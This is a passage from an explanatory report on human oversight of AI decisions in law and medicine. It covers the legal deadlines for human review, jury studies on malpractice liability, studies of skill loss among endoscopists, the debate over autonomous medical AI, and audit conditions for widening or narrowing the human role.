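
| Type of high-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
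| Existing systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore run an old credit model for years without having to meet Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

Some American rules specify which professionals must decide. California's health code, which the patients suing Cigna rely on, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, it has also explicitly barred an AI tool from doing so itself. Under a federal rule, section 422.566 of Title 42, a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review a case before a Medicare Advantage plan denies care as medically unnecessary. Medicare Advantage plans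 are private plans that provide public health insurance, mainly to older Americans. Like Article 14, these rules don't set a minimum time for the review.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to a statement by the Prime Minister's Office. He wants an international agreement that includes human oversight. The call creates no legal duties, and much of it concerns AI that could improve itself without human direction. It doesn't address practical questions such as whether 72 seconds per case is enough in a hospital.

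### How people assign blame

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also read the scan and what it had found.

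| What the jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but jurors were much harsher when the AI had been right. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right. This would explain why knowing the AI's error rate made jurors more lenient. But part of their harshness may be reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has ignored evidence that a radiologist working alone never had.

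The order of work may matter too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up from March 2026 with 282 participants, in which the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in his duty when he looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he looked both before and after. Having the person judge first may therefore offer some legal protection, in addition to the advantages described earlier. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of effort, because the radiologist who looked first also looked twice.

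*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a doctor gave a cancer patient either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one, with or against an AI's advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same choice. The participants were 1,202 American adults (who stood in for jurors), 1,358 German adults, and 248 German physicians (included because German courts rely on medical experts). The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

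| Dose given | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Recommended this dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Recommended the other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Recommended this dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Recommended the other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the physicians' highest rating, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

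In all six comparisons, the same dose looked more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Following the AI thus gave the doctor some protection even when its advice was unusual. When the AI advised against standard care, accepting and rejecting its advice got similar ratings, because the doctor could follow either the AI or medical custom, but not both. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which reported the original experiment with 2,000 American adults.

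These experiments measure first reactions to short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before a trial. The ratings also moved by less than a point on a seven-point scale. But the fear of a lawsuit can change doctors' behaviour even if they don't know exactly what a jury would do.

### How liability pushes people towards the machine

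Suppose missing a bleed is 19 times as bad for patients as ordering a needless follow-up scan. By the threshold rule given at the start, a radiologist should order the follow-up whenever she puts the risk above 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose the AI has flagged the scan, and she knows a jury would hold its warning against her. If this makes a miss feel twice as bad to her, she will order a follow-up whenever she puts the risk above 1/39, or about 2.6%. Patients with a risk between 2.6% and 5% will then get scans that, by the original weights, they would be better off without.

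Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind both juror studies, describes the same pressure and points out that it leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients and higher health costs for everyone else. It also undermines the reason for having a radiologist, who was supposed to correct the machine's false alarms. If she accepts every flag to protect herself, the hospital doesn't get the independent second opinion it pays for.

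Responsibility can also have the opposite effect. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people responsible for a decision may change good recommendations because they want to contribute something and avoid feeling like a rubber stamp. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone will notice the change. Overriding a flag leaves a record that a lawyer can use, while raising a risk score slightly may go unnoticed.

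A hospital can reduce the pressure on staff to follow the software by recording the radiologist's first reading and reasons, keeping up-to-date figures on how often the software's flags are wrong, and promising to defend staff who follow the procedure carefully but turn out to be wrong. When a decision causes harm, the hospital should review it just as closely whether staff agreed with the software or overrode it.

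### Dividing the duties

The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* says that liability in medicine has traditionally fallen on clinicians, and argues that the law now has to consider developers, manufacturers and health organisations too. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

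A reasonable rule is to give each duty to the party that can carry it out, and to hold that party liable if it doesn't. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model. The deploying organisation chooses where to use the model, how many cases each person gets and what happens to staff who disagree with the model. The person making the decision usually controls only how carefully they examine each case.

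| Party | Duties | Example of a failure it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model, disclose its error rates and the cases it wasn't tested on, correct known faults | Hiding that the software performs badly on one type of scanner |
| Deploying organisation | Set the goal and cut-off, check the model on local cases, staff the review, hear appeals, keep the override log | Giving a reviewer 400 long files a day |
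| Individual decider | Examine the evidence, record an honest judgement, report faults and impossible workloads | Approving a refusal without opening a file they had time to read |

Responsibility for the same missed cancer can then fall on different parties. If the developer warned that it had never tested the software on a hospital's new scanner and the hospital used it anyway, the hospital should answer for the miss. If the developer knew of the problem and kept quiet, the developer bears most of the responsibility. The radiologist should answer for the miss if she had enough time and a clear image but didn't look at it. Several parties can be at fault at once.

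People who suffer harm shouldn't have to work out which party failed before they can get compensation. They will usually find it easiest to claim from the organisation that made the decision about them, which can then recover the money from the developer if the model was defective. The EU's new product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will also make it easier to claim directly from developers. It covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, and someone injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove negligence. The directive doesn't cover every kind of loss, and it probably wouldn't cover a wrongly refused loan.

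Green proposes that, before any of this, a public agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it. This would be slow, and excessive for a tool that sorts incoming mail. But a few months' delay would be worth it to find out that a formula doesn't work before an agency uses it to send debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people.

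The individual decider also needs a way to refuse the role. A reviewer who realises that she can't examine 400 files a day should be able to report this in writing and send back the remaining cases marked as unreviewed. Her manager then decides whether to hire more people or issue the decisions without a human signature, and is accountable for that choice.

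## Revising the human role as skills fade and models improve

A joint procedure that works at launch can fail later even if nobody changes its rules. People lose practice at work the machine has taken over, the mix of cases shifts, and the supplier replaces the model with a better one. The earlier deferral example, in which the machine decides 700 routine cases and a person decides 300 difficult ones, shows what each change does.

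| What changes after launch | Machine alone, right per 1,000 | Machine and person, right per 1,000 | Person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 896 | 941 | +45 |
| The person's accuracy on difficult cases falls from 85% to 75% | 896 | 911 | +15 |
| Difficult cases fall from 300 to 100 | 952 | 967 | +15 |
| A new model is right on 99% of routine cases and 88% of difficult ones | 957 | 948 | −9 |

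With the new model, the joint procedure gets 948 cases right, seven more than at launch. A manager who tracked only that total would report an improvement, although the organisation is now paying for 300 reviews that make its decisions worse. To notice this, the organisation has to keep measuring how accurate the machine and the person are on their own.

The person can also become more valuable when the mix of cases changes. If the number of difficult cases rises by 200 to 500, the person adds 75 right answers, provided the extra work doesn't make them less accurate.

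### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The most direct evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the software. The study compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

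Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, according to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The rate dropped by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

Something other than lost skill might explain the lower detection rate in the later group. The study was observational, and it did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without the software were selected at random. The share of women also fell from 62% in the earlier group to 55% in the later one, but men are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised the later rate.

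Margondai and colleagues report another objection, that two related measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination went from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20% is almost the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate and narrowly missed statistical significance, so it hardly counts against skill loss. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, which may mean the doctors were missing mainly small growths, but the study included only about 90 advanced adenomas, too few to rule out a substantial change.

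A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

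| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Their results don't rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Ordinary learning over some 17 months could have hidden a loss among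 the inexperienced doctors.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, compared more than 4,700 examinations at one centre over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that unaided detection did not decline, and improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. Some of the researchers had helped develop the software. Together, the three studies make some loss of skill plausible, but the size of the loss is uncertain, and skills may recover once people stop using AI.

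Even a temporary loss would matter to a clinic that uses AI for only some patients. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. If a clinic gained those 8 points in its aided examinations but lost 6 points in its unaided ones, as in the Polish study, it would have to use the software in at least 43% of examinations to keep its overall detection rate from falling.

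### What people stop practising

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of causation, though on much simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some participants could ask GPT-5, which already had the solutions, but lost access without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had lost access solved 71% of these last problems, compared with 77% for those who had never had it.

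People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect motivation, although the groups did about equally well on a test beforehand. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions, so the experiment more likely shows that people fail to learn or get warmed up when a machine does the work. That is a bigger concern for trainees than for a surgeon with 28 years of experience. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles and suggests encouraging people to attempt a problem before they get help.

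Automation can erode the skills that someone supervising a machine needs most. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that pilots' manual flying skills survived automation largely intact, but their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next got worse.

Not every tool weakens its users' skills. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can take over the whole problem. There is therefore good reason to expect a different result from language models, though Margondai and colleagues rightly call this a hypothesis for now.

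### Human and computer teams in chess

People can also keep their skill but find that it no longer helps. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Kasparov later promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers beat teams that included grandmasters to win an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Kasparov credited the win to their method of working with the computers, and it became a popular example of synergy.

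In chess, teams of people and computers once had an advantage over computers alone, but it didn't last. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best mixed teams. Human players had not become worse, but the machines had improved so much that a person who overruled them was usually wrong.

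Chess suits machines unusually well. Every game ends in a clear result, a computer can play millions of practice games against itself, and nobody has to justify a move to the person it harms. Both sides see the whole board, so a human partner has no extra information to offer. The rules also fix the goal, so the partner could contribute only skill.

Some medical work is fairly close to this. A mammogram contains most of the evidence a reader uses, and a biopsy can later show whether a suspicious area was cancer. Deciding whether to operate on a frail patient is very different, because the answer depends on what the patient wants and on facts that someone has to think to ask about.

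### The dispute over autonomous medical care

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal JAMA that much of medicine may follow the same course as chess. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, predicts that AI alone will probably do better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do such work by itself in some clinical settings by 2030.

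Medical Economics lists several results in which AI outperformed physicians or ordinary care. In 159 simulated consultations, physician raters judged Google's AMIE system favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for the doctors they rated. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost. In a trial with diabetic patients, a voice-based AI found the best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under ordinary care.

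The test conditions contributed a lot to some of these gaps. The doctors in the Microsoft comparison could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Margondai and colleagues add that the cases came from a series chosen for extreme difficulty and that the doctors were generalists. The insulin trial is more persuasive because it involved real patients, but part of its gain may come from the AI's ability to adjust doses more often than a clinic can.

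Emanuel and his co-authors also argue that a doctor who corrects a better machine makes its decisions worse. They rely on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. They also cite algorithm aversion and the Polish colonoscopy study. This evidence mostly concerns doctors who see the machine's answer and then make the final decision. It is much weaker evidence about procedures that give doctors only the cases where they do better than the machine.

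They acknowledge serious limits. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, models still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, and doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies. They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports. Two of the four have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

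Those interests are a reason to look closely at their choice of studies. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But GPT-4 and o3, which they cite in their favour, are outdated too. Newer models would probably strengthen their case, though that is a forecast. The physician Vinay Prasad, who finds their prediction plausible, points out that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend.

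Physicians who replied agreed with more of this than the headlines suggested. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it a curated set of facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. It was still unclear whether AI could get those facts from a patient. In an Oxford study he had cited, AI was much worse at diagnosis when laypeople consulted it than when it received a written case.

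Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that those laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms. A participant who read "the worst headache of their life" might tell the AI only about a bad headache. Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer a study of 461 real online visits, in which an AI questioned patients and then recommended treatment. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations above those of the physicians, who saw the patients and had access to the AI's advice.

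This is their best evidence on the point, because no person prepared the facts. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, apparently discussing the same study, notes that it covered simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the reviewers were not blinded. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. Those cases went to a doctor, so the study supports deferral at least as much as autonomy. Wachter himself now expects AI to learn to assemble the facts of a messy case, so the two sides disagree mainly about when that will happen.

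They disagree more about what counts as better care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji warns that doing well on measurable steps, such as following guidelines, does not always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested clinicians using AI, so it is not evidence against AI alone, but it does show why high marks for taking a history can't settle whether care is better. That would require a trial that assigns patients to AI, a doctor or both and compares their health.

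Wachter also compares doctors with doormen. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover only later what he did besides opening the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a doctor who makes worse decisions might kill people. Both points are fair, and which matters more probably varies by task.

No trial could resolve the disagreement about responsibility. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, says in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, go further in an article described in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026), arguing that clinicians must take responsibility for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because AI cannot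 accept risk or answer for the outcome.

This argument is strong when a treatment trades a longer life against a more comfortable one. It is weaker for a small change in an insulin dose, where a doctor could agree on a goal with the patient, let the AI adjust the dose, and take responsibility for the arrangement as a whole.

### Checking whether the arrangement still works

A hospital has to divide work between staff and AI before this dispute is settled. It can check its arrangement regularly, starting with a random sample of cases that staff judge without AI. With written cases or stored images, staff can save their answer and then see the machine's, so the patient still benefits from both. This is harder during a live procedure. If the software raises the share of patients in whom an adenoma is found by 8 percentage points, switching it off in 50 of every 1,000 colonoscopies would leave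 about four patients with an undetected adenoma. To prevent this, a second observer could watch the software's output and point out anything the doctor missed before the examination ends.

Unaided cases also give staff practice, and *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls restoring lost practice the most straightforward remedy for skill loss. Nobody has established how much practice is enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75%, a hospital needs about 250 unaided cases from before the change and 250 from after it. Detecting a fall to only 80% takes about 900 of each, so most hospitals will have to test a team as a whole rather than each person, as with override records.

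Seeded cases, which have known answers, test whether people still catch the machine's errors. The trial in Pakistan described earlier included a good example. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a patient with drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a test result that the doctors had never received. Physicians with access to flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with sound advice.

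A hospital should mix such errors with sound recommendations, and remove the seeded cases before they can affect a real patient.

Each new model needs new baselines for the model alone, the person alone and the two together. Staff have to take part again because they learned when to trust the old model, and the new one may fail on different cases. The hospital can run the new model on current patients, with its output hidden, and on a private set of past cases. The set should stay private because published tests may have been in a model's training data. Margondai and colleagues cite signs that models had memorised parts of a well-known programming test. Contracts should require suppliers to announce updates, because otherwise a hospital may not know that its baselines are out of date.

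### Conditions for changing the human part

The organisation should decide how it will respond to each possible result before it sees any. Otherwise, a supplier that wants to sell more automation and staff who want to keep their work can each argue for the interpretation that suits them.

| What the review finds | What happens to the human part |
|---|---|
| Staff beat the machine on a type of case that it now decides | Widen it: send those cases to staff |
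| A new model, new equipment or a new group of patients arrives | Widen it until the new baselines are ready |
| Staff catch fewer errors than before, but the machine still makes errors they could catch | Keep it, restore practice and reduce the caseload |
| The machine beats both the staff and the pair on a type of case in two successive reviews | Narrow it: let the machine decide those cases, with random checks |
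| The machine wins on every type of case, and neither the law nor the organisation's aims require a person to decide each one | End case-by-case review, but keep appeals, audits and a named person in charge |

"Beats" here must mean "does better by more than chance would explain", in a comparison that uses the organisation's own weights for each kind of error and includes the cost of people's time.

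Lawmakers are starting to consider conditions of this kind. Wachter and Emanuel, despite their dispute, had proposed with Alon Bergman that governments license clinical AI much as they license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill for American states that would give an AI provider a provisional licence for two years, and a full one once it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

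The bill sets a clear test, but an AI could pass it by matching a prudent doctor and still do worse than that doctor would with the AI's help. The bill's default is also risky. If the state does not decide within 90 days, the company gets its provisional licence on its own sworn statement, so a slow agency would expand the AI's role without checking anything. It would be safer to keep the existing arrangement until someone has looked at the evidence.

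Organisations should be slower to end a human role than to widen one, because ending it is harder to undo. The Norwegian doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout their trial, so their results don't show that someone could return to a task after five years away. A hospital that lets software clear normal scans could have a small group of radiologists keep reading a random sample of those scans unaided. Their readings would provide the human baseline for the next review, and they could train others if the software had to be withdrawn.
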